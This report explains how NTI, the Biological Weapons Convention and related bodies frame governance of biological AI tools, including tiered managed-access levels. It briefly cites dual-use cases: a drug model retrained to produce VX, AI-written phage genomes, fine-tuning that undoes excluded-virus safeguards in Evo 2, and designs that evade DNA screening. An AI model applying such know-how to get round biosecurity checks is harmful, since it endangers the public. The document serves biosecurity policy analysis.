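# How NTI and international biosecurity bodies frame the governance of AI and biological design tools

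## The tools, the threats and the organisations involved

Biological AI tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, that produce predictions, insights or designs. Scientists use them to develop vaccines, medicines and industrial enzymes. Specialists in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate spread of disease, worry that some of these tools could also help someone make a biological weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has published proposals and convened experts on this risk since 2023. Governments discuss it in Geneva at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975.

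One disagreement is over whether to worry mainly about pandemic pathogens, meaning agents that can spread widely from person to person and cause a pandemic, or about biological weapons of every kind. The other is over who should be allowed to use the tools, and on what conditions.

### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, but working out the shape in a laboratory is slow. A structure prediction tool predicts the shape from the sequence. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, correctly predicted the shape for about 90 per cent of the sequences in its tests.

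Protein design tools start from a desired property, such as the ability to bind a particular molecule, and propose a protein that might have it. A program called RFdiffusion can draft a new structure, and another, ProteinMPNN, can then find a sequence likely to fold into it. A laboratory still has to make and test the candidates. Experts interviewed by Carter and colleagues put the success rate at 20 to 50 per cent for the tasks that the tools did best. The older method, directed evolution, repeatedly mutated a natural protein, so the results stayed close to the original. Design tools can produce proteins that differ much more from natural ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a working fluorescent protein from the model ESM3 that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with its closest known relative. It also reports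 that researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these genomes worked in the laboratory.

AlphaFold 2 makes predictions rather than designs, so strictly it is not a biological design tool. Carter and colleagues excluded such predictors from their 2023 definition of a "biodesign tool", though they drew on them in the analysis. The broader term "biological AI tool" comes from *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) and covers both prediction and design. There is good reason to include prediction, because a tool that estimates how deadly or transmissible an emerging virus is, to use their example, would help both a vaccine developer and someone trying to make the virus worse. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the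 research institute RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) sorted 1,131 tools into eight categories, including one for tools that predict the properties of pathogens and another for tools that predict how pathogens interact with their hosts.

A general chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns from ordinary text and answers in ordinary language on almost any subject. In biology it works rather like a well-read tutor, gathering and explaining what people have already published. A biological design tool, by contrast, handles a narrow technical question and returns a sequence or structure that a layperson can't interpret. Even asking the question takes training. To improve how a protein binds its target, for example, the user may have to specify where particular atoms sit.

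The two also need different controls. Developers make chatbots safer partly by training them to refuse certain requests and by filtering their output. Zakaria argues that safety rules built around these methods do not fit models that work directly on genes and proteins. Many design tools need only modest computing power and public data, so export restrictions on hardware do not stop people from building or using them. Developers often publish the tools in full, including the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and the code can run and alter the model without oversight, and nobody can recall the copies.

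### More people able to do harm, or worse harm

The term "biological design tool" comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) by Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford. He wanted to separate two dangers that people tended to conflate. Chatbots put existing capabilities within reach of more people, while design tools increase the worst harm that a skilled group could do. Without either kind of AI, most individuals cannot obtain dangerous agents and only a few groups could cause large-scale harm. With both kinds and no safeguards, more people can cause more severe harm.

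To assess the risk from chatbots, Sandbrink looked at why earlier weapons efforts failed. A virologist with a doctorate led the biological work of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and one hypothesis is that he did not understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained. Much laboratory skill, however, is tacit, meaning that people rarely write it down. Sandbrink thought that AI assistants could supply undocumented tweaks that someone could in principle put into words, and could combine knowledge from several specialisms, but would help little with manual skills.

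The concern about design tools rests on the hypothesis that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often. If design tools could overcome this trade-off, someone might use them to build a pathogen worse than anything in nature. Sandbrink also worried that more predictable, better targeted agents would be more attractive to militaries. The United States never put the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might harm its own troops. In the nearer term, Sandbrink expected design tools to weaken DNA synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA run on orders and customers, because a new design may not resemble any known threat.

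Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative" in 2023, and the evidence since then is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, though novices with access made modest gains on intermediate steps. On computer-based biosecurity tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chatbots therefore seem to widen access, much more clearly for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work. According to one analysis Chan and colleagues cite, the laboratory barrier is overstated too. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed; the bacteriophages come closest.

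The division of labour between general-purpose language models and specialised biological design tools is the part of this framing that has aged worst. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general-purpose model, designed new protein binders on its own, and that the binders worked in experiments. Sandbrink had already written that language models might one day outdo specialised tools at design. Claude's result complicates any policy that manages access to specialised tools but leaves chatbots for others to govern.

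### Pandemic pathogens, or every biological weapon

One argument for concentrating on pandemic pathogens is the scale of harm they could cause. A poison or a non-contagious germ harms roughly the people the attacker exposes, but a contagious agent spreads from person to person, so a small release could become a global catastrophe. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* describes a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which a fictional extremist group used AI to engineer a virus, causing a pandemic with more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. NTI chose those numbers for the scenario, so they illustrate the concern but do not indicate how likely such a pandemic is. A narrow focus is also practical, because most of biology has nothing to do with pandemics. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to prioritise capabilities tied to large-scale harm, partly to avoid burdening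 useful research.

Toxins may be easier to make than pathogens. A toxin is a poison made by a living thing, or a synthetic version of one. It can be a single protein, and design tools handle single proteins best. Carter and colleagues expected toxin designs to come first, with pathogens "further into the future", and found uncertainty about whether the tools would ever reliably design something as complex as a pathogen.

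*Biological weapons*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists twelve agents that past weapons programmes tried to produce, including anthrax, botulinum toxin, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease and a fungal disease of rice. Of the twelve, only smallpox and pneumonic plague spread readily between people. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans all twelve as weapons.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether policy should cover only pandemic risks or all biological weapons. Those who rank risks by their worst outcome will accept gaps in protection against less severe ones, but anyone who focuses on the most likely attacks, or on what governments have already promised to prevent, will find a pandemic-only policy too narrow. If a protein design tool is good at designing toxins but doesn't help with viruses, for example, a pandemic-only policy would leave it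 open to everyone, while a policy covering all biological weapons might require checks on who uses it.

### What the treaties ban

Article I of the BWC, reproduced in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, commits each state party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", when the types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same commitment covers any weapon, device or delivery system designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The article does not list specific agents.

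Whether the treaty bans a biological agent depends on what the agent is for. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to develop a vaccine, but putting the same bacterium in a warhead breaks the treaty, and so does keeping far more than vaccine work could explain. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. *Biological Agents*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), credits it with keeping the ban comprehensive as science changes. Article I covers a new pathogen or toxin designed by an AI model without needing an amendment. States confirmed this breadth in 2006 at the treaty's Sixth Review Conference. According to a United Nations record, their declaration covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", whether they affect people, animals or plants.

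A purpose test is far harder to apply to software. A company hosting a design tool can see what protein a user requests, but seldom why. Access rules therefore have to rely on what can be checked beforehand, such as what the tool can do and who is asking. The BWC also binds governments, not companies. It affects private developers only indirectly, through Article IV, which requires each state to prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory.

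Chemical weapons have their own treaty because diplomats decided to negotiate on them separately from biological weapons. After the Second World War, negotiators dealt with the two together and made no progress for years, as UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) recounts. Britain then proposed splitting the talks and starting with biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not enter into force until 1997.

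Both the Biological Weapons Convention and the later Chemical Weapons Convention cover toxins. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical treaty, explains the overlap in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes", whatever its source, so toxins made by plants or bacteria qualify. Like the biological treaty, the chemical treaty bans substances according to their intended use. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, are for verification, and a poison missing from them is still illegal as a weapon. The schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. OPCW notes that they omit the other seven of the nine toxins that an expert group judged most relevant to investigations of alleged use.

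### Five threats sorted

The table takes five threats, assumes a hostile purpose in each case, and shows which rules would cover them.

| Threat | Pandemic-only policy | BWC | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious engineered virus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthrax | No | Yes | No |
| Protein toxin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crop disease | No | Yes | No |
| Nerve agent | No | No | Yes |

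Anthrax is a notorious weapon that can kill many of those who inhale it, but a strict pandemic-only policy would miss it because it does not normally pass from one person to another. Such a policy would also miss the protein toxin, because toxins are "not infectious and cannot self-replicate", according to *Biotoxin bootcamp*, which Clapham, Vignati and Romero Cantú wrote for diplomats at the OPCW. A crop disease could cause hunger across a region without infecting anyone. The BWC covers it because the treaty also protects plants. The chemical treaty does not, because the damage comes from infection and the definition of a toxic chemical mentions only humans and animals.

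Nerve agents fall outside the BWC because they are synthetic chemicals that no organism makes, but AI models can generate them. Kuiken (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes researchers who retrained a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Zakaria's survey of biological tools includes a category for small-molecule design, so a regulator who starts from the tools may end up covering chemical weapons unintentionally.

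### The organisations

NTI works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Its biosecurity programme, NTI | bio, says it aims to prevent "catastrophic biological events". It convenes the AIxBio Global Forum, which grew out of a recommendation in the 2023 report. The programme's aim is closer to the pandemic side of the dispute, but its language covers a wider range of harms. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025), which came from the Forum, warns of "harmful biological agents, including those that could cause a global biological catastrophe". NTI | bio also does technical work. Jaime Yassif of NTI mentions a data standard for informing DNA suppliers what an AI-designed sequence is meant to do.

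The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI helped found, develops practical safeguards for the life sciences, including DNA synthesis screening. IBBIS and Microsoft set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences can evade that screening.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute in Geneva that supplies diplomats with research and ideas on arms control. It cannot negotiate or enforce treaties. The BWC's member states, 189 by UNODA's count, do the negotiating, and since their 2022 Review Conference they have had a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened its August 2026 meeting by pointing to reports of AI designing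 viruses not previously seen in nature.

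## NTI's 2023 report and the AIxBio Global Forum

Much of NTI's later work on AI and biology follows from the report that Carter and colleagues wrote for it in October 2023. They interviewed more than 30 people who worked on AI, biosecurity, biology or the governance of new technology. That August, they discussed their early findings with them and other experts at an online workshop. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a White House official, academic biologists and Sandbrink. Almost all worked at American or British institutions.

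The report's five authors did not try to get the experts to agree, and they wrote the recommendations alone. It therefore makes sense to read the report's survey of divided opinion separately from its proposals, which only the authors endorse.

### Where the experts disagreed

Nearly all the experts thought that a malicious person could use a chatbot to learn how to do harm with a toxin or pathogen, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Some told Carter and colleagues that a chatbot added very little to a search engine, and that a novice would not notice when it made things up. Others were more concerned about people who already had some training. A molecular biologist moving into virology, for example, would have laboratory skills and a better chance of spotting the chatbot's mistakes. The experts also disagreed about how much practical laboratory knowledge a chatbot could pass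 on and how much an attacker would need.

Experts disagreed about how capable biological design tools would become, and how soon. Some expected designs unlike anything in nature within five years. Others expected slow progress, because biologists had little reliable data linking a sequence to what it does in a living body. Predicting how one protein binds one molecule is fairly easy, but predicting what a change will do in a whole cell is much harder, and predicting how an infection will move through a population is harder still. Carter and colleagues cited COVID-19, where scientists had the virus's genome early on but could not tell from it how the virus would spread or how severe the disease would be.

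The experts disagreed less about the near term. Many shared Sandbrink's worry about DNA synthesis screening, and few were concerned about automating laboratory work.

### Catastrophe as the motive, any agent as the subject

Carter and colleagues described a wider range of harms than the pandemic suggested by their warning of a "global biological catastrophe". When they described how someone might misuse the tools, they nearly always named toxins alongside pathogens, and usually added "other biological agents". They expected protein design tools to yield toxins before pathogens, and the experts saw a risk of other harmful proteins, such as prions, which cause fatal brain disease. Some experts also feared that chatbots would draw attention to ways of causing economic or environmental damage, such as by attacking farms or vulnerable ecosystems.

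NTI took up the subject because of the prospect of a catastrophe, but the proposals are not limited to catastrophes. Testing an AI model before release could reveal whether it helps with toxins as well as viruses, and DNA suppliers already screen for both. Only the proposals on pandemic preparedness are specific to contagious disease. Carter and colleagues wanted any restriction on a design tool to match its risk, but they did not specify which types of tool to restrict.

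### Three layers and six recommendations

The report proposes three layers of defence: guardrails on AI models, checks at the point where a digital design becomes physical material (usually a DNA order), and pandemic preparedness for whatever gets past the first two. The experts did not think any layer would stop everyone, and Carter and colleagues described each as a hurdle that lowers an attacker's chances. Most of the report is about the AI models, because that layer needed new solutions.

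Their six recommendations were:

1. Set up an international "AI-Bio Forum", where AI developers and biosecurity experts would share good practice, identify new risks and establish norms.
2. Find faster ways for governments to regulate, such as writing policy jointly with outside experts, and give experimental bodies an expiry date.
3. Adopt existing guardrails at scale. These were testing before release, channels for users to report hazards, technical limits on harmful output, and access controls.
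4. Research the guardrails that still raised open questions, which were control over access to design tools, to computing power and to training data.
5. Require DNA synthesis screening by law, improve it so that it can recognise new designs, and extend customer checks to other suppliers, such as contract laboratories.
6. Invest in AI for pandemic preparedness, including early detection and faster vaccine development.

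### Why access to design tools stayed a research question

Access controls therefore appear twice, as a measure ready for broad use and as a subject for research, mostly because of who holds the models. Companies with large chatbots already ran them on their own computers and gave users access through an API, largely for commercial reasons. This let them monitor requests, block some of them and update the model. Most design tools came from universities, where scientists were used to publishing their work openly.

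Carter and colleagues found that researchers share their models openly for practical as well as cultural reasons. Peer reviewers often need access to a model before a journal will publish the work, and other scientists expect to alter and build on it. A university group may lack the staff and infrastructure to host a tool and check its users. Restrictions might also fall hardest on researchers in poorer countries. Several academics thought the norms could change, but only if funders and publishers joined in.

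Many of the experts were pessimistic about controlling computing power. Many design tools needed little of it, and people could adapt some large language models on a laptop. Developers were also working to reduce the computing power needed for training, so such controls would probably weaken over time.

Training data was hard to control because much of it was already public and copied in many places. Pathogens also account for an outsized share of the DNA and protein records in public databases, so removing these records would damage general protein research as well as public health work. Carter and colleagues thought it more feasible to manage databases that were still private, such as company records linking protein structure to function.

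NTI's 2023 report left open several questions about restricting access to biological design tools: which types to limit to legitimate users, how to verify those users, how much useful work the limits would prevent, and what other obstacles there were. NTI's 2026 framework for managed access is an attempt to answer them.

Later developments have supported their caution about open tools. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a survey of the field for NTI, reports that Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, appeared six months after the original. It had comparable capabilities and took a quarter of the computing power to train. Restricting one tool may therefore delay access to its capabilities by only a few months if another group publishes an equivalent. By contrast, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* for spring 2026 describes companies that train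 on private data and keep their latest models to themselves, which may prevent some misuse but also leaves outsiders unsure what the models can do.

### What the tools have done since 2023

A committee of the U.S. National Academies covered similar ground in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It found that AI tools could already design toxins, including some that might evade DNA synthesis screening, but that the harm would probably stay local. The tools could model at most a few narrow features relevant to making an existing pathogen more virulent. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

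These findings support the order NTI's experts had expected, with toxins first. They also sharpen the dispute over scope, because the existing capability had local effects, while the capability that could lead to a pandemic did not yet exist. Anyone who wanted rules only for pandemic risks could conclude in 2025 that there was little yet to restrict. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the US government would name datasets and capabilities in advance and assess the risk if they appeared. One trigger was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself.

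Something close to that trigger has now happened. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that researchers had published the AI-designed bacteriophages in *Science*. Of the 285 genomes, 16 (about 6 per cent) produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus they resembled. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they could also kill strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus.

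This partly overturns the National Academies' finding. An AI model has written complete viral genomes that work, which no tool could do when the committee reported. But the viruses infect only bacteria, and Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told The New York Times that they were very similar to natural species. It is unknown whether the method would work as well with other groups of viruses, and with a success rate of 6 per cent it is hardly predictable. NTI's experts had thought that modest changes to existing agents would be more reliable than wholly new ones, and this result fits that view. The capability they placed "further into the future" took less than three years to arrive for one very simple kind of virus. Teran found that new biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations.

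In the same work, the developers put into practice an idea that Carter and colleagues had left to research. They excluded viruses that infect humans, and similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised them in The New York Times for doing so when "they don't get any guidance from anywhere". Hanke and his colleague Thomas Inglesby argued in *Science* that other developers may be less careful. According to Scientific American, they warned that someone could partly undo the precaution, though they said how easily was an open question.

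American rules do not fill this gap. In July 2026 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, issued a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The agency told The New York Times that the policy does not prohibit computer-based work unless it involves an "entity of concern". Smallpox is plainly one, but Hanke said scientists have no agreed way to judge whether a virus that an AI model has just invented is one too.

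The 2023 report's account of chatbots has dated faster than its account of design tools. Its experts found chatbots imprecise on technical questions and most useful to beginners. By late 2025, Teran reports, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outscoring human virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialities. Several leading companies had concluded that their models, without safeguards, might be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Automation, which few of the 2023 experts saw as a danger, has also advanced. Teran describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments at an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, though such laboratories can still handle only specific kinds of work.

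### From a recommendation to a Forum

NTI acted on its own first recommendation within six months. More than 25 people attended the first meeting of the International AI-Bio Forum, held online on 10 and 11 April 2024. NTI lists participants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. The group was wider than the one behind the 2023 report. Participants wanted to include countries without advanced AI of their own, and one argued that the benefits of AI would require investment while "the risks will come for free".

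Participants at a June 2024 meeting in Cambridge, England, worked on a research agenda and proposed pilot projects to safeguard design tools, according to NTI. Two working groups met that autumn, one on guardrails for design tools and the other on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Teran counted more than 50 experts across the two sessions. The group on design tools discussed how to screen the tools' inputs and outputs. It concluded that future screening would have to consider a protein's structure or predicted function, in addition to comparing sequences with known threats.

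The Forum, now called the AIxBio Global Forum, has since produced regular surveys of the technology. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* says that they come out every six months and draw on published work and input from roughly 10 to 20 experts, and that a Forum working group reviews the drafts. The surveys report disagreements among experts. Some of the 21 experts Teran consulted for the first one considered genome models revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming.

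Teran's spring survey returned to DNA order screening, a subject of the 2023 recommendations. US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in February 2026 that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers. Analysts pointed out that the bill relied on checking orders for similarity to known sequences, the method NTI's experts had expected design tools to defeat.

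### The July 2025 statement

The Forum's public statement appeared in July 2025 with 40 signatories, and NTI now lists 43. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Four of the 2023 report's five authors signed. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only signatory listed with a major AI developer. Affiliations are listed "for identification only", so the signatures do not commit the signatories' employers.

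The signatories repeated both of Sandbrink's warnings, that more people could become able to do harm and that the harm could be worse. They listed toxins among the things AI models could already design, but their examples of greater harm were pathogens that are more virulent or spread more easily among people. Their worst case was an event as damaging as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse". They also warned that new agents might escape disease surveillance, resist medicines or get past DNA synthesis screening, and that weaker defences might make biological weapons look more useful as a tactic. The statement does not mention the attacks on agriculture that some experts raised in 2023. Like the report, it is not limited to pandemics, but it emphasises them more.

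The statement's requests are very general. The signatories called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to "work together" on governance and technical guardrails. NTI alone made more specific requests in its announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asked governments and private funders to pay for the development of guardrails, and funders of biology to consider biosecurity when they award grants. It also wanted governments to spread good practices, as they emerged, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. NTI's list contains no separate request to industry, and a company could endorse both documents without changing how it releases a model.

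### Comparing tests across borders

In 2023 Carter and colleagues urged developers to test models before release, although the experts they consulted did not agree on how to test or what would count as safe. The Forum's newest working group is working on part of that problem. NTI launched the group in 2026 with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, provides technical advice. Its members come from organisations that develop or run biological tests of AI in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States.

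NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) explains that two laboratories testing the same model may get different scores if one sets its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max". Published results don't always give the setting, so a government comparing the scores could mistake a difference in method for a difference in the model. The group plans a shared reporting template to make differences in method visible.

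NTI also wants to keep people from drawing wrong conclusions from sound tests. A capability evaluation measures how well a model does on set tasks. A safeguard evaluation measures whether controls block harmful help, so a model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the dangerous capability. An uplift study compares people who have access to AI with people who don't. According to NTI, none of these measures biological risk directly. To infer risk from a score, an evaluator has to show that the model removes an obstacle that would otherwise stop a particular kind of attacker, or that it makes the harm worse. A higher score on written questions may mean little if the attacker still lacks materials or laboratory skill.

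The group covers general-purpose models and biological AI tools, and it addresses "deliberate biological misuse" in general, not just pandemics. Members may discuss only what is already lawfully public, and they may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or biological protocols. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to attend the same meetings, but they also exclude unpublished results, which may matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model. The rules also prevent the group from addressing a complaint some experts made in 2023, that specialists' reluctance to describe risks in detail was holding back safeguards.

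It is also difficult to decide what to do with the results. Several experts told Teran that the field had produced many measurements without first settling how much risk to accept. The working group plans an exercise in which members apply the same finding to a decision about release and examine why their answers differ. Members could be interpreting the evidence differently, assuming different kinds of attacker, or working for organisations that accept different levels of risk. The group's planned products do not include a common risk threshold.

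### What the Forum can ask and what it can require

The Forum cannot impose requirements. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes a platform that issues statements, guidance and recommendations. The Forum's members are individual experts and officials, not states that have accepted obligations. The evaluation group's reporting rules will be voluntary. NTI also rules out certifying evaluations, auditing or endorsing a company's safety framework, and deciding for others whether to release a model.

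A few of the experts interviewed in 2023 wanted a stronger, formal international body for AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others told Carter and colleagues that AI changes too quickly and affects too many sectors for such central oversight. NTI's Forum can meet, publish and revise its advice without waiting for governments to negotiate. But that advice becomes binding only if a government puts it into law, a funder makes it a condition of a grant, or a company writes it into its own rules.

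## NTI's 2026 framework for managing access to biological AI tools

In January 2026 Sarah Carter, lead author of NTI's 2023 report, and Greg Butchello of NTI proposed answers to the questions about access that the report had left open. Under their approach, which they call managed access, only users who pass specified checks can use a biological AI tool. They sort the tools into four levels of risk and suggest checks for each level, with stricter checks for riskier tools. The framework is voluntary, and they expect different groups of developers to adapt the details.

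### Why access comes first

A developer can build safeguards into a biological AI tool, such as screening requests for signs of danger, marking designs with a hidden watermark, or recording what the user was trying to make. But if the code, training data and weights are public, a skilled user can remove these safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Carter and Butchello therefore treat control over access as the basis for the other safeguards.

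The argument comes from an earlier NTI report, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), in which Carter, Wheeler and colleagues examined built-in safeguards, mainly for protein design tools. They worked from the hypothesis that such safeguards would also need managed access, and they recommended developing a framework for it.

One safeguard in the 2024 report was to exclude data on viruses and toxins from a model's training. Many of the experts doubted that this would work, because a good model might infer what was missing from related data. Later tests on the genome model Evo 2, whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, suggest that exclusion has an effect but that others can partly reverse it. According to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the model performed poorly on some tasks involving human viruses.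 Some of the same researchers then trained it further on sequences from those viruses. It became better at predicting human viral sequences it had not seen and which COVID-19 variants would escape immunity. That supports NTI's hypothesis, at least for this safeguard.

A developer can release some parts of a model and withhold others. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new modelling technique. A skilled user with the code and training data can rebuild the model if they can afford to train it. Releasing the weights with the code gives users the finished model.

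Carter and Butchello began with six interviews about real cases, with people who had set up or considered managed access. The interviewees' organisations included American national laboratories and funders of biological research. Another 15 people commented on an early version of the framework, and participants in a virtual workshop discussed a full draft in September 2025. As with the 2023 report, the recommendations are the authors' own.

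### Four levels and two routes

Users can either download a full model or send requests to it through an API. For each level, the table gives Carter and Butchello's example and the users they would admit by each route.

| Risk level | Example | Full model | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Broad protein or genome model, not validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
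| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus | The same, with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on variants | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to access the tool |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate if they have a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. An institutional email address can help show this link. A host that does not know the institution can check whether it has a website.

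Users with "a reason to access the tool" pass those checks and several more. The host confirms their identity more firmly, with a call or a government-issued document. It also looks for evidence that they are part of the scientific community, such as publications or conference attendance, and checks that they have completed training on misuse, if a course exists. These checks are mostly about who the user is, and Carter and Butchello suggest asking users to explain their reason only when the other evidence isn't reassuring enough.

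Only users who need a specific project have to document their plans. The host might check a grant or the institution's oversight of the work and contact a colleague who knows about the project.

From level 2 upwards, API access to a tool requires the same checks as full release of a tool one level lower. The strictest checks therefore apply only to the full release of level 4 tools. No tool is off limits to everyone, since someone with a verified project can receive even a level 4 model in full.

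The checks are lighter because the host of an API can monitor requests and investigate unusually heavy use. But Carter and Butchello say that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped, and a host that doesn't monitor its API would be relaxing the checks without the safeguard that justifies doing so.

When a host releases a full model, it has to rely partly on the licence to control access. Users of level 2 tools could share them only with other identifiable, legitimate users, while users of level 3 and 4 tools could not share them at all. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello suggest requiring users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or letting them work with the weights on protected computers that prevent copying.

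Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those that DNA suppliers make when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen or toxin. Suppliers often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello justify the lighter checks by noting that a biological AI tool produces only information. They would add oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots.

### The gene-therapy example, check by check

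The level 3 example is a model trained on genomes of adeno-associated virus, which doctors commonly use to carry therapeutic genes into a patient's cells. Patients already immune to the virus may not benefit, so the model designs variants that can evade existing immunity. The same ability would be dangerous if it worked on a harmful virus. Carter and Butchello think the model is unlikely to generalise to other viruses, and they rate it as medium risk.

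Suppose a university researcher wants to use the tool through an API. The host automatically confirms her email address and checks that she belongs to the university. It doesn't have to see her passport, read her publications or ask what she plans to make. The host then monitors the requests she sends.

If she wants to download the model instead, perhaps to retrain it on her own data, she also has to prove her identity through a call or an official document. The host looks for publications or other signs that she works in science, and for a training certificate if a suitable course exists. The licence forbids her to pass the model on. She doesn't need to show a grant or have a colleague confirm her plans, because those checks apply only to the full release of a level 4 tool.

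### Choosing a level, and the problem of toxins

To choose a level, developers compare their tool with a list of ways someone might misuse it. Carter and Butchello adapted the list from the Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published in September 2025. The index's researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in their survey. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning that they should be assessed case by case. More than 60 per cent of the tools of highest concern were open source, according to Zakaria. Managed access comes too late for the versions already released, though it could still apply to their successors.

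A tool's level can also rise if it was trained or tested on new experimental data that nobody else has, can produce designs unlike anything on record, or can work across many organisms.

Carter and Butchello say their central concern is the design of pathogens, including variants of high-risk pathogens that do not exist in nature. Their list of misuses also includes making protein toxins more harmful, designing new ones, and finding new toxic small molecules. Many of the pathogen entries refer to agents with "significant weaponization or harm potential", so a non-contagious agent such as anthrax could qualify.

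Yet none of the four worked examples is a toxin design tool. A company might have a model that redesigns protein toxins to kill cancer cells, which would closely match one of the listed misuses. The model's private laboratory data and novel designs would raise its level, but it works on only one family of proteins, and a toxin can't spread from person to person. None of the three additional factors concerns the scale of the harm, so the company would have to decide for itself how a severe local poisoning compares with a pandemic.

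If the company chooses level 2, anyone can use the API without checks. At level 3, users would need an affiliation, and at level 4 they would also need proof of identity. Level 3 seems a sensible minimum, because the gene-therapy model is at that level even though its purpose is medical and it probably won't work on other viruses, and a tool that can directly make a toxin more harmful shouldn't have weaker controls.

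General protein design tools are harder to assign to a level. Many could help someone design a toxin although nobody built them for that, and the closest worked examples are at levels 1 and 2. Moving them all to level 3 would put checks on much ordinary research, and Carter and Butchello expect only a minority of tools to reach the higher levels. Screening individual requests might work better. *Risky Business* describes a method NTI has developed for screening the inputs to protein design tools.

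### Objections

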